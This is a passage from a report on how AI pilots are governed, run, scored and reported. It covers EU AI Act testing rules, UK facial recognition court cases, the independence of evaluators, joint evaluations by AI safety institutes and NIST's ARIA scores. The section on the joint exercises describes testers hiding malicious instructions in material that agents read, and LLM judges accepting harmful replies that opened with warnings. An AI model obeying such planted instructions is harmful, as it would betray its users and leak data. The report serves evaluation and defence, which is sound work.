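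| Fines under the Act | None if the company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith | No such exemption |

Article 57 provides the exemption from fines, so a sandbox includes its own waiver, but the duty to compensate remains. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) explains that the authority can also suspend a test, temporarily or permanently, if there is no effective way to reduce a significant risk.

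Outside a sandbox, Article 60 of the Act applies to high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, decide on welfare benefits or screen job applicants. The 2026 amendment added systems in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The company must have a written agreement with any deployer about who is responsible for what, which would address one of the main complaints in the FCA's consultation. It must also use qualified supervisors and be able to reverse or disregard the system's output.

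The people on whom the company tests the system, whom the Act calls subjects, must give informed consent beforehand. Under *Article 61*, the company must tell them:

- the aims of the test and any inconvenience it may cause them
- the conditions of the test and how long they will take part
- their right to refuse or withdraw without giving a reason or suffering for it
- how to ask for the reversal of a decision
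- the test's registration number and a contact for further information

The company must date and document the consent and give each subject a copy. Subjects who withdraw can demand the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data, though withdrawal doesn't undo what the company has already done.

If a serious incident occurs, the company must report it to the national authority and immediately reduce the danger. If it can't reduce the danger, it must suspend the test until it can, or end the test. It must also have a procedure for recalling the system quickly. Inspectors can arrive unannounced. The company is liable for any damage under EU and national liability law, so a subject's chance of compensation depends partly on the country.

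These protections are stronger than what a customer would get from general consumer law alone, but they would probably not help Dana. An assistant that only explains repayment options does not assess anyone's creditworthiness, so it is unlikely to count as high-risk, and the bank would not need her consent under the Act. Even if it did count, losing a flat would probably not be a serious incident, since the Act's definition centres on death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights law. Under the reversal requirement, the bank could correct Dana's credit record, but it could not make the landlord offer her the flat again.

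### People who never agreed

The consent rule protects people only if they are free to say no. Someone who owes a bank money may worry that refusing will count against them. The bank can reduce that worry by offering a human adviser who is as quick as the AI system and can agree to the same repayment terms. It can also hide the list of refusals from the staff who handle arrears.

Requiring consent can also make a test less informative. Suppose a city wants to test a model that looks for mistaken welfare claims, and 30 of 1,000 applicants have made one. If half of the other 970 agree to take part but only a fifth of the 30 do, the city has 485 correct applications and six mistaken ones. Six are too few to show much about how many mistakes the model misses, and the people who agreed may differ from those who refused. A city might therefore prefer to test without consent, as Amsterdam did when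 it went ahead with Smart Check despite its welfare council's objections.

An unrepresentative sample does not justify live tests on people who refuse. The city could do a shadow run instead, if data protection law allows it. That would still use personal data without permission, which some applicants would reasonably resent.

Sometimes it isn't clear whose consent is necessary. The Act defines a subject as a person who participates in the test. The 2026 amendment lets member states allow road tests of AI in cars, for example, under a new Article 60a that keeps the duties on consent, withdrawal, incidents and liability. It leaves out the requirement that outputs be reversible, which makes sense because a car can't undo its braking. A volunteer in the passenger seat is clearly a subject. A pedestrian crossing in front of the car bears some of the same risk but hardly participates in the usual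 sense, and no company could collect consent from everyone on the street.

The Act makes one explicit exception to consent, for law enforcement. Police may test a system without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but only if neither the test nor its outcome has any negative effect on the subjects, and they must delete the personal data afterwards. These conditions are sensible because people who cannot refuse a test should not be harmed by it. However, the exception is weak on transparency because police register their tests in a non-public part of the EU database. Someone who was part of a test may never find out, and so would not know to complain.

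### Live facial recognition

Live facial recognition in Britain strains that trade the most. Cameras scan faces in a public place, and software compares them with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. If it finds a likely match, it alerts officers, who decide whether to stop the person. Everyone who walks past becomes part of the exercise, and asking for consent would defeat its purpose because a wanted person could refuse.

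The first major legal challenge to police use of live facial recognition concerned trials by South Wales Police. In the *Bridges* case of 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled for Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, because the force's policy did not make clear enough who could be on a watchlist or where officers could place the cameras. It also found that the force had not done enough to check the software for bias by race or sex. These duties applied even though the force was still testing the technology.

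The second challenge concerned London's Metropolitan Police, which by then was using the technology under a standing policy rather than as a trial. The High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026) describes what happened to Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who supports young people affected by violence. In February 2024, near London Bridge, the system matched Thompson's face to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped and questioned him, asked him to prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints.

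#### The police case

The police use the technology mainly to locate people they need to find, according to *Anya Proops KC and Raphael Hogarth for successful Met Commissioner*, published by 11KBW, the barristers' chambers that represented the force. The argument for testing it on the street is that a laboratory can't reproduce the conditions that matter. People in a crowd turn away, wear hats and block one another from view. Hardly any of them are on the watchlist, and an officer has only moments to judge whether an alert is correct.

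The police can also argue that the intrusion is slight for most people. The Met's system immediately and automatically deletes the biometric data of anyone who does not match, and blurs their image. The force's September 2024 policy allows deployments only in places with high crime or where missing people are likely to be, for protective security at sites such as major events, or where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be present. Senior officers must authorise each deployment after an assessment of whether it is proportionate.

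#### The critics' case

Critics reply that a small intrusion on each person adds up when the police scan a whole crowd, and that people have no practical way to opt out. The claimants' lawyers argued that plans for permanent cameras would make it "impossible" for Londoners to travel without being scanned, according to *Court challenge over Met Police's use of live facial recognition lost*. Silkie Carlo of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, who brought the case with Thompson, said scanning at protests could also deter people from attending.

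People who are wrongly flagged have no more choice than the rest of the crowd, and a low error rate can make these errors seem rarer than they are among the people the police stop. Suppose 50,000 people walk past a camera and ten of them are on the watchlist. The system spots eight of the ten and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others, or five people. Only 0.01 percent of the passers-by who are not on the watchlist trigger an alert, but five of the 13 alerts, or 38 percent, are wrong. The police might prefer to publish the first figure, but the second is more relevant to an officer deciding how to approach someone.

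As with Smart Check, calling a deployment a trial makes no difference to the people whom officers stop or arrest because of an alert.

#### What the court decided

The High Court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. It found that the Met's policy, unlike the one in *Bridges*, had clear enough rules on who could be on a watchlist and where the police could use the cameras. Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, called the ruling a "significant and important victory for public safety". Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the claimants were set to appeal.

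The judgment is weaker support for street testing than the commissioner's reaction suggests. The claimants accepted that the police could use the technology in principle. They argued only that the policy gave officers too much discretion, not that it was disproportionate or that the Met had breached its equality duty. Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* reports that the judges found Thompson and Carlo had "no more than faintly asserted" the risk of racial discrimination. The court also refused to admit expert reports on the technology's reach and effectiveness, because neither was relevant to whether the policy was lawful. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, concludes that the case's narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. A police force can't cite the ruling as evidence that the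 technology works well or treats groups equally.

The case also did little to settle who should answer for Thompson's stop. The court considered only the September 2024 policy, which the Met adopted more than six months after officers stopped him. Organisations should improve their rules after a mistake, but a court that then judges only the new rules will not decide whether the old ones were adequate. Someone in Thompson's position needs a quick way to get an explanation, an apology and, where appropriate, compensation, without challenging an entire policy.

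#### Testing without stopping anyone

The EU's rules do not apply in Britain, but their exception for law enforcement suggests a fairer way to test. A stop like Thompson's is a negative effect, so police relying on the exception would have to run the cameras without acting on the alerts. They could add volunteers to the watchlist, have them walk through the crowd, and count how many the system recognised and how many other people it wrongly flagged. With enough volunteers from different ethnic groups, they could also compare detection rates. They could test for the error that affected Thompson by recruiting pairs of siblings and putting only one of each pair on the watchlist.

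Such a test would scan passers-by without their consent, so it would still need a clear legal basis and public notice. It would also require officers to ignore a correct alert for a dangerous suspect, which is the best argument police could make against it. Police could reduce that problem by limiting the watchlist to volunteers, because the system would not identify any real suspects.

A silent test could not show how officers behave after an alert, and much of the harm to Thompson came from what the officers did next. Police could study this by staging false alerts for volunteers without telling officers which alerts were false. They could then record whether the officers checked the picture carefully, explained the stop and accepted reasonable proof of identity. Only a live deployment can show how many wanted people the police would find, but by then they would know roughly how often to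 expect a mistaken stop and could arrange redress before the first one happened.

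## Who runs the pilot

A police force that staged false alerts to test its own officers would choose the software, recruit the volunteers, keep the recordings and decide whether outsiders saw the results. If it hired a university to do the counting, the test would look more independent, but the force could still withhold an embarrassing result.

Independence in a pilot is easier to judge as five separate powers: choosing the system, choosing the tests, holding the data, paying, and deciding what to publish. Few organisations have all five or none. The table shows the usual arrangement, which a contract or a law can change:

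| Organiser | Chooses the system | Chooses the tests | Holds the data | Pays | Decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Yes, its own | Yes | Test cases, but rarely customers' records | Usually | Yes |
| Deployer | Yes, from those on offer | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes, unless a law or contract requires disclosure |
| Outside tester | No | Partly, with the client | Only what the client shares | No, the client pays it | Rarely |
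| Regulator | From those that apply | Partly, by setting conditions | Firms' reports, and records it can demand | For its own staff | Yes, for its own findings |
| International body | Open or volunteered systems | Yes, once members agree | Mostly public or artificial test cases | Members or donors pay | Yes, once members agree |

TORTUS had most of these powers when it tested its note-taker, since it designed the measure, ran the test and wrote the chapter that the MHRA published. In Utah, Doctronic's own physicians judged its renewals, but the state published the figures. In the audit of Amsterdam's Smart Check, the city held the records and ran every test, but the audit was fairly independent because journalists chose the tests and published what they found.

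Independent evaluators also need continuing access to the system. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts an evaluation as independent only if the evaluators can use their own judgement and report freely, run and repeat the tests, and keep doing so over time. An outside tester with three months of access may be free to criticise a product, but if the vendor updates the model in month four, the tester can't check whether the criticism still applies.

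### Outside testers with a client

Singapore's assurance pilot required an outside firm to do the testing, but the organisers did not see the results. In the sandbox that followed, results also stay with the deployer and the tester unless one of them asks to share them, according to the AI Verify Foundation. Regulators may observe unless a participant objects. Participants must publish some details of their methods, such as the risks they considered, the difficulties they met and the effort involved.

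Confidentiality probably helped to attract companies, and the published methods are useful to others. But a traveller who uses an airport's chatbot can't find out how often it failed, and outsiders can't check whether the tester was lenient with its client. Testers may have a reason to be lenient, since the sandbox's organisers expect some testing firms to use the sandbox to win paying work, particularly if they have already done one exercise for free.

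Some participants in the pilot wanted accreditation for testing firms, and standards that would lead two testers of the same system to the same result (AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*). Accreditation could exclude incompetent testers. It would do less about a difficult client, because the client would still choose the firm, pay it and keep the results. If a common fund paid testers and assigned them to deployers, the client would no longer choose or pay the firm, but would still keep the results. The sandbox's organisers are working towards covering part of the testers' fees, but they plan to give the money to the deployer.

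### Partners and outsiders in Kenya

OpenAI supplied the model for the first Kenyan study of AI Consult, paid for the study and had staff among its authors. According to OpenAI, Penda Health built AI Consult on top of the model, so Penda was testing its own product.

The argument for such partnerships is that outsiders, such as a university team, could not have set up the study alone. Penda controlled the record system and had the authority to coach its officers.

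The argument against involving partners is that they shape the question, even if they never alter the results. The first study's main results concerned errors in officers' notes. AI Consult comments on those notes, so it was most likely to do well on this measure. The later trial, led by outside researchers, measured treatment failure and found no significant difference.

That trial was only partly independent of the partners. The University of Birmingham reports that its experts ran the trial with support from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research. But Penda supplied the clinics, officers and records, and an OpenAI model produced the advice. Public support for the researchers doesn't show who paid for every part of the trial.

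The partners do not appear to have hidden the weaker result, since their own study also reported no significant difference in how patients felt. The two studies differed mainly in what they were designed to measure. A sensible division of work would let the partners build and run the system, while someone with no stake in it chooses the main outcome in advance and has a written right to publish. The pilot could then draw on Penda's knowledge without letting Penda or OpenAI decide how success is measured.

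### Three institutes test one model

If independent testers disagree about the same system, a deployer needs to know whether one of them made a mistake. A network of government AI safety institutes, founded in November 2024, ran into this problem in its first joint exercise. The institutes of the US, the UK and Singapore each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download, on two of the same public benchmarks. One consists of school mathematics problems. The other tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes something up. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores, out of 100:

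| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, first result | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Mathematics, after correction | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

In mathematics, Singapore had used the same eight worked examples as the US and still found more than twice as many wrong answers. The institutes shared their code, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to their limits on reply length and the way their software picked out the final answer. A model can solve a problem and still be marked wrong if the program cuts off the reply too early or picks out the wrong number. After they corrected this, Singapore's score rose to within 0.2 points of the American one.

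The gap in reading comprehension had a different cause. The US institute told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two gave basic instructions. Singapore also supplied four worked examples, and the UK supplied none. All three scores can be right, since they measure how well the model does with and without careful preparation. The lower scores are more relevant to a hospital whose staff will type quick, plain requests.

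The institutes chose these benchmarks to compare testing methods, knowing they were probably too easy to separate good models. The exercise succeeded at that, but it was not a sector pilot, because nobody tested an application at work. Its lesson applies directly to procurement, since a buyer who compares two vendors' scores from different testers may be comparing the testers' scoring software.

### Later rounds

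The second exercise, in early 2025, covered ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts to see whether two models would give harmful help with matters such as crime, privacy and copyright. Singapore ran the tests in every language, and institutes with native speakers marked the replies. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that an LLM judge disagreed with the human markers on 18.9 percent of replies in Japanese and 15.0 percent in Telugu. Often the judge had accepted a reply that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

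Local law could also change a verdict. One prompt was meant to get the models to infringe the copyright of *The Waste Land*. Canada's institute, which marked the Cantonese replies, pointed out that T. S. Eliot's copyright expired there in 2016, so a model that helped would have done nothing wrong. In the UK, where copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, the poem is protected until the end of 2035. Markers in the two countries could correctly give the same reply different verdicts, however carefully they worked, so the testers have to decide beforehand whose law applies.

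The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that act by using software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) includes a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. On average, one agent acted safely in about 46 percent of tasks and the other in about 23 percent. Some of this apparent safety was due to the agents' lack of skill. When testers hid malicious instructions in the material an agent had to read, the agents resisted them better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian markers attributed this to the agents' trouble following the Farsi instructions and using the translated tools, and expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved.

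The other strand tested hacking skills, and some attempts failed because of the testers' mistakes. The instructions for one task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. On one of the two benchmarks, a keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. A more capable agent might have worked around most of these faults, but the scores probably understate what the two models could do.

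Korea and Singapore have since run a smaller exercise that is closer to ordinary office work. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes tests of whether agents can complete common multi-step tasks without leaking sensitive data. Even without an attacker, an agent may leak information because it fails to identify it as private.

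### Who did what in the joint exercises

Some members of the joint exercises had much more power than others. Adan and colleagues examined the role of all ten members in the three exercises and found that the institutes in charge always ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya started by marking Kiswahili replies. In the third exercise it also wrote ten new fraud tasks, covering phishing and impersonation, which brought risks from its own region into the test. But Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring method. The published reports do not show Kenya running a model in any round.

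Money doesn't fully explain this, because Canada has no record of running a model either. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from the documents whether the two countries chose their roles. Still, the automated judges in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya had the Kiswahili speakers best able to spot the errors, but it had little control over the scoring.

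The same researchers looked at twelve evaluations of AI in Africa. Teams that designed their own tests but depended on others for computing, data or model access never achieved more than partial independence. This follows partly from the researchers' definition of independence, which includes being able to run the tests. Their cases are more informative about cost. Sunbird AI in Uganda, one of the two most independent teams, needed only about 20 hours of processor time for one of its studies, paid for by a foundation grant. A Barcelona team analysed pregnancy scans from hospitals in five African countries on a single consumer graphics card. Its African co-authors were credited with collecting images but had no part in the design or analysis. The hospitals could probably have afforded the card, but they lacked the expertise and authority to run the study.

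Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant in a joint exercise have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. This seems right for any country that intends to test systems itself, because grading outputs that someone else collected is poor preparation for running a test.

### What international bodies add and lack

The joint exercises show why an international body can be worth the effort. A single institute would have struggled to find qualified markers for ten languages, and three teams found the scoring fault in mathematics by comparing their work. A country with few testers can also adopt a shared method instead of inventing its own. A health ministry may trust a result more if it doesn't come only from the vendor's home government.

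That last advantage has limits, because members have their own aims. NIST (2026) stated that its AI centre, which represents the US in the network, would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in its discussions. Agreement among members is evidence that a method is acceptable to several governments, but it doesn't show that the method works.

The bigger weakness is that the network can't order a company to hand over a model and has no patients, claimants or customers of its own. This may be one reason its work has stayed so far from the workplace. In July 2026 the network, by then called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, completed its first guidance for outside testers, *Best Practice* (2026). It covers automated tests of models with existing benchmarks, but not agents, red teaming, how to interpret results, or studies of whether people do a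 task better with AI than without. A hospital could use it to choose a model for its summariser, but would need other guidance to find out whether the summariser helped its doctors.

### A toolkit for police

INTERPOL, the international police organisation, and UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute, have tried to help police forces do such work themselves. They launched their Toolkit for Responsible AI Innovation in Law Enforcement in June 2023, with EU funding. It has seven parts:

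- an introduction to responsible AI
- a set of principles
- a roadmap of what a force should have in place
- a questionnaire on whether the force is ready
- a questionnaire on the risks of a particular use
- a workbook for recording decisions from planning to monitoring
- a technical reference book

Use of the toolkit is voluntary. UNICRI (2023) stressed at the launch that national authorities keep "full autonomy" over their use of AI.

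INTERPOL then asked its member countries for volunteers to test the toolkit, and national and local agencies from 15 countries tested it. Their feedback went into a revised version in February 2024, according to INTERPOL and UNICRI's *README File* (2024). The revision added advice on drawing up an AI strategy, and examples and case studies to illustrate what each question means and how serious it is (INTERPOL, *Revised toolkit empowers law enforcement with responsible AI practices*, 2024). These additions suggest that officers may have found some of the questions hard to apply.

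This was a test of a guide, like the EU expert group's trial of its assessment list in 2019, in which the Dutch national police took part. Such a test can show that officers understand the questions and have time to answer them. It can't show that a face recognition system is accurate, or even that forces which complete the questionnaires make fewer mistakes. The fact that agencies in 15 countries tested the toolkit is therefore not a good reason for a police chief to buy a system.

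The guide could be tested more rigorously. Two teams could complete the risk questionnaire separately for the same system, to see whether they reach the same rating. After a year, the force could compare the rating with the complaints and errors that had occurred. If systems rated "low risk" caused as much trouble as the others, the questionnaire would need rewriting, even if officers liked it. Northeastern University reports that thousands of officers have trained with the toolkit, but that doesn't show whether it works.

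The next stage, AI-POL, is also EU-funded and works with police agencies in five countries. It includes training for senior officers, readiness assessments, and guidance on generative AI and counter-terrorism. Its two planned pilots will test ways of building public trust and transparency, not AI systems. One intended result is that two agencies learn how to "dispel common myths and misconceptions" about police AI, according to the EU Global Threats programme's *AI-POL*.

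That aim shows how much the choice of question matters. Some distrust comes from misunderstanding, which police can reasonably correct. But Shaun Thompson, whom London officers stopped after a false match, had a good reason for distrust that an information campaign would not remove. The pilots should therefore be able to show that the public is right to distrust a system, and the agencies should say in advance what they would change in that case.

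### An international body with its own system

An international body can run a pilot itself when it has a system, the data and a use for them, as weather forecasting shows. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, funded by a group of European states, began publishing experimental forecasts from its own AI model in October 2023. It kept issuing its official forecasts from a conventional physics-based model, so the trial worked much like a shadow run. In February 2025 the centre made the AI model operational alongside the conventional one. It reported that the AI model beat the best physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20 percent.

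This trial had little formal independence, since the centre built the system, chose the tests, held the data, funded the work and published the results. But the centre released each forecast before anyone knew the weather, so other forecasters could compare it with what happened, and the centre could not leave out the days it forecast badly without others noticing.

Few deployers can copy this in full. A hospital, for example, can't post predictions about its patients on the internet, but it could submit each prediction to an outside body before the outcome is known and let that body do the scoring. The hospital would still control the system and the patients' records, but it could not choose which cases count.

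## Scoring and reporting a pilot

An outside body that scores a hospital's predictions has to turn thousands of results into a few numbers that managers can use. Each step in that process loses some information, and readers can judge the final numbers only if they know what was left out.

The ARIA pilot run by NIST, the US standards institute, is a good example because NIST published scores from several steps of the calculation. According to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), five organisations submitted seven applications. The three tasks were discussing a television series without spoilers, planning a meal around someone's diet, and planning a trip.

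None of these tasks comes from medicine, banking or any other field where a deployer would run a sector pilot. Spoilers stand in for dangerous information, meals for the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias, and trips for false statements made with confidence. The stand-ins let NIST reuse one test environment, but a good score for keeping spoilers secret doesn't show that a bank's chatbot would keep a customer's balance private. The *ARIA Program Overview* states that NIST did not design ARIA for certification or oversight. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) explains that ARIA also sets no pass marks.

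The pilot combined scripted tests, red teaming and field testing. The script for the meal planner had eight prompts, including requests for hamburgers and hot dogs that would suit someone with a nut allergy or coeliac disease. Each application had guardrails, or rules about what to reveal and what to withhold, so both revealing a spoiler and refusing to give permitted information counted as violations. Field testers asked about a series, meal or trip of their choice.

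Seven annotators then assessed 508 dialogues and made 1,582 annotations. Red teamers and field testers also filled in questionnaires.

### From many answers to one score

NIST converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 10, on which a higher number means more risk, and combined them into a Contextual Robustness Index. NIST (2025) gives these scores for three of the applications:

| | A: travel | B: television | C: meals |
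|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted tests, annotators | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming, annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming, testers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| **Red teaming, combined** | **2.88** | **3.55** | **3.39** |
| Field testing, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| **Field testing, combined** | **2.36** | **4.29** | **2.80** |
| **Overall** | **2.88** | **4.29** | **6.30** |

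Application A's overall score takes four steps to rebuild:

1. The red teamers' score comes from two questions, one on how many of their attacks succeeded and one on how relevant the replies were. The results were 1.98 and 2.50, which average 2.24.
2. The annotators' scores on eight questions about the same sessions average 3.52.
3. The average of 2.24 and 3.52 is 2.88, the combined score for red teaming.
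4. Field testing scored 2.36 and the scripted tests 0.72. The overall score is the highest of the three, so it is 2.88.

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) confirms that NIST took the maximum at the top and means below it, except in some of the field testing, where it used medians.

Taking the maximum keeps two good results from hiding a bad one. With an average, the three overall scores would be 1.99, 3.38 and 4.16. The order would stay the same, but Application C would no longer stand out, even though its scripted tests went much worse than anything else in the table. In other cases the order would change too. An application that scores 1, 1 and 7 looks worse than one that scores 4 on everything if we take the maximum (7 against 4), but better if we take the average (3 against 4).

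### What the averages hide

NIST averages scores at the lower levels before taking the maximum, so a serious problem can still fail to show up in the final score. Application A's worst result on any single question was 7.41, for superfluous information in field testing. NIST averaged that result with better ones, then dropped the field testing score because the red teaming score was higher. If NIST had taken the maximum at every level, Application A would have scored 7.41 instead of 2.88, and its main reported problem would have been superfluous information in ordinary use rather than its behaviour under attack.

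That would probably be a worse summary. The three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 for superfluous information in field testing, so these scores may reflect how annotators used the scale more than how the applications performed. The category that includes this question had only 65 annotations, compared with 964 for the category on risks. Superfluous information is also less serious than a broken guardrail, yet the two count equally in the annotators' average. NIST plans to explore weighting.

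Using the median instead of the mean can also change the result. Application B's field testers gave it 5.00 for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, 1.67 for accuracy and 0 for revealing spoilers. The median of these five scores is 5.00 and the mean is 3.33. With the mean, the combined score for field testing would fall from 4.29 to about 3.46. The overall score would then be the red-teaming score of 3.55, which reflects attacks rather than ordinary use. Neither method is wrong, but a reader who sees only "4.29" can't tell how much the score depends on which one was used.

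A median can also hide a minority of answers. In a worked example from NIST's *ARIA Participation and CoRIx*, three users answer a question with 0, 0 and 1. The median is 0, which doesn't reflect the third user's concern. If the question were whether a reply contained something dangerous, the third user's answer would be the one to look at first.

The score for validity and reliability excludes field testers' ratings of the statement "I can rely on the application". One reason to leave them out is that people can trust an unreliable system, but the score does include the testers' opinions on accuracy. NIST matched the questions to the score only after testing, which risks favouring a result, but says it could match them before testing in future.

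The score also doesn't show how often annotators were unsure. In the larger of two sets of annotations on guardrail violations, they answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. In another 223 cases, they gave no verdict because of their answer to an earlier question. Violations make up 29 percent of the "yes" and "no" answers but 19 percent of all 964 annotations. A report that gives either percentage should also give the counts.

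### When testers and annotators disagree

Field testers were happier than annotators with the travel and meal planners but less happy with the television application. The two groups answered partly different questions, so a gap between their scores does not always mean they disagreed.

Field testers gave Application B 0 for revealing spoilers, the best possible score, while annotators gave the same sessions 3.26 for guardrail violations. The testers may have missed spoilers in series they did not know well. But the annotators also counted permitted information that the application withheld, while the testers were asked only about what it revealed. An application that withheld too much would produce this pattern, with no spoilers and middling scores for helpfulness and completeness. The developer would need to read the dialogues before adjusting the guardrail, because missed spoilers call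 for a stricter one and excessive withholding calls for a looser one.

For Application C, annotators scored the scripted tests 6.30, while field testers scored their own sessions 2.03. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gap: users missed problems that annotators spotted, the application handles single automated prompts poorly, or the script did not reflect how people plan meals.

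The first reason can explain only a small part of the gap. Annotators answered the same five questions about both kinds of session, and their average on those questions fell from 6.30 for the scripted tests to 2.84 for field testing. Most of the difference therefore comes from the sessions rather than from who judged them. Some of the scripted prompts, such as a complaint that the ingredients should have included cheese, also make sense only within a conversation.

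Even so, the developer should not dismiss the 6.30. The script covered allergies and coeliac disease, which few of the 19 field testers may have asked about, so an application that pleased most of them could still be dangerous for someone with a nut allergy.

### Why the scores cannot rank the applications

NIST warns against comparing its columns because each combines a different application with a different task. Application A used a proprietary LLM to plan travel, Application B an open-source one to discuss television, and Application C a fine-tuned open-source one to plan meals. The gap between Application A's score of 2.88 and Application C's 6.30 could come from the model, the task or the prompts, so it doesn't show that A is less than half as risky as C. To separate these causes, NIST would have to give several applications the same task, with the same script and comparable testers.

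Even then, a ranking would need margins of error, which the pilot's method does not yet provide. Greenberg and colleagues point out that Application C's high scores came from small samples and fed directly into its overall score.

Taking the maximum makes this problem worse because it tends to select upward errors. Suppose an application's true score is 3 on all three kinds of test, but each test is equally likely to give 2 or 4. Over many repetitions, the three results average 3. The highest of the three is 4 in seven cases out of eight, so the overall score averages 3.75. An application with fewer tests of each kind would have noisier results and tend to look riskier than an equally good one with more.

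NIST treats the whole tree of scores as the result, not just the number at the top. Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is "often insufficient" for such complex systems. Buyers will still want a single number, so whoever publishes one should print the lower-level scores on the same page.

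### What a pilot report should state

Scores are only part of what another organisation needs before it can use the results. A pilot report should state:

1. the version of the application, including the model and its instructions
2. the setting
3. who used it and what training they had
4. what the organisers compared it with
5. how many people and cases they tested
6. what failed, how often and how badly
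7. what they changed during the trial
8. the stopping rule and why the trial ended
9. who paid and who had an interest in the result
10. what the deployer decided

Most of the list comes from medicine. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) sets out DECIDE-AI, a checklist for small, live trials of AI that advises clinicians. DECIDE-AI covers the first seven items and funding. CONSORT-AI, from 2020, serves a similar purpose for randomised trials. It extends CONSORT, a general guideline for such trials. The 2025 update to CONSORT added items on funding, conflicts of interest and the assessment of harms, according to ECRIN's *CONSORT 2025 statement*. The updated checklist, in *CONSORT 2025 Statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), also includes an item on why a trial ended or was stopped.

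The tenth item needs to be added because the purpose of a pilot is to inform a decision. DECIDE-AI comes close to covering this, since its users discuss whether the results support the intended use, but a hospital can publish encouraging results and then quietly drop the tool. Other hospitals would want to know why, especially if the tool cost too much or staff disliked it.

Organisers should fill in as much of the list as they can before the first case. If a hospital decides in advance that a rate of dangerous omissions above 1 percent means failure, it can't later describe a rate of 2 percent as promising. The protocol *PREP-Eval v1.0* has evaluators describe their criteria for success and the uncertainty of their estimates before they choose a method. NIST's *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, published in September 2026, outlines the components of an evaluation in the style of its pilot.

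### How well researchers follow the checklists

Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, checked 74 reports of medical trials against CONSORT-AI. Almost all the reports stated the system's intended use, but only 23 percent fully reported its version, 36.5 percent fully reported an analysis of its errors, and none fully reported how the researchers handled poor or missing input.

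These figures make the reports look slightly worse than they are. Ko and colleagues counted an item as fully reported only if the researchers had answered every part of it. A report that named the model version but didn't say whether it had changed during the trial did not count as fully reporting that item. With partial credit, the score for reporting how users handled the input rose from 34 to 69 percent, but the score for reporting on poor or missing input reached only 5 percent.

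Part of the problem is that the CONSORT-AI checklist was designed for older kinds of AI, which often work on inputs such as scans. Researchers can set a minimum resolution for a scan, but setting a minimum quality for a question that a worried patient types is much harder. The checklist also has no item for the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model, and only 27 percent of the reports included it. Two hospitals using the same version of a model can get different results because their system prompts differ.

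Early live studies have similar gaps. In *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025) checked 19 studies of AI for glaucoma against the DECIDE-AI guideline. The studies met 84.7 percent of the generic items, such as objectives and statistical methods, but only 30.3 percent of those specific to AI. None cited DECIDE-AI, but about half appeared before it was published in May 2022, so the results are better evidence of poor reporting than of researchers ignoring the guideline.

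Wider use of the checklists might improve reporting. In Ko and colleagues' review, the nine reports that cited CONSORT-AI covered 64 percent of the applicable items, compared with 47 percent for the rest. But careful researchers may be more likely to cite a guideline, and those nine reports were no better at stating the version. Journals and regulators could probably achieve more by refusing reports that omit the version or the number of failures. However, *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, an October 2026 review that recommends both guidelines, warns that completing a checklist does not certify that a tool is clinically useful.

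### Four pilots against the list

The table applies the list to four pilots from earlier sections. The Airlock column covers TORTUS's note-taker, and the Penda column covers both studies of AI Consult.

| | Singapore | Airlock | Penda | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version and changes | Testers of the airport chatbot changed their priorities partway | Results given with each safeguard on and off | GPT-4o; coaching added after the first month of the first study | Tighter rules proposed for several drugs |
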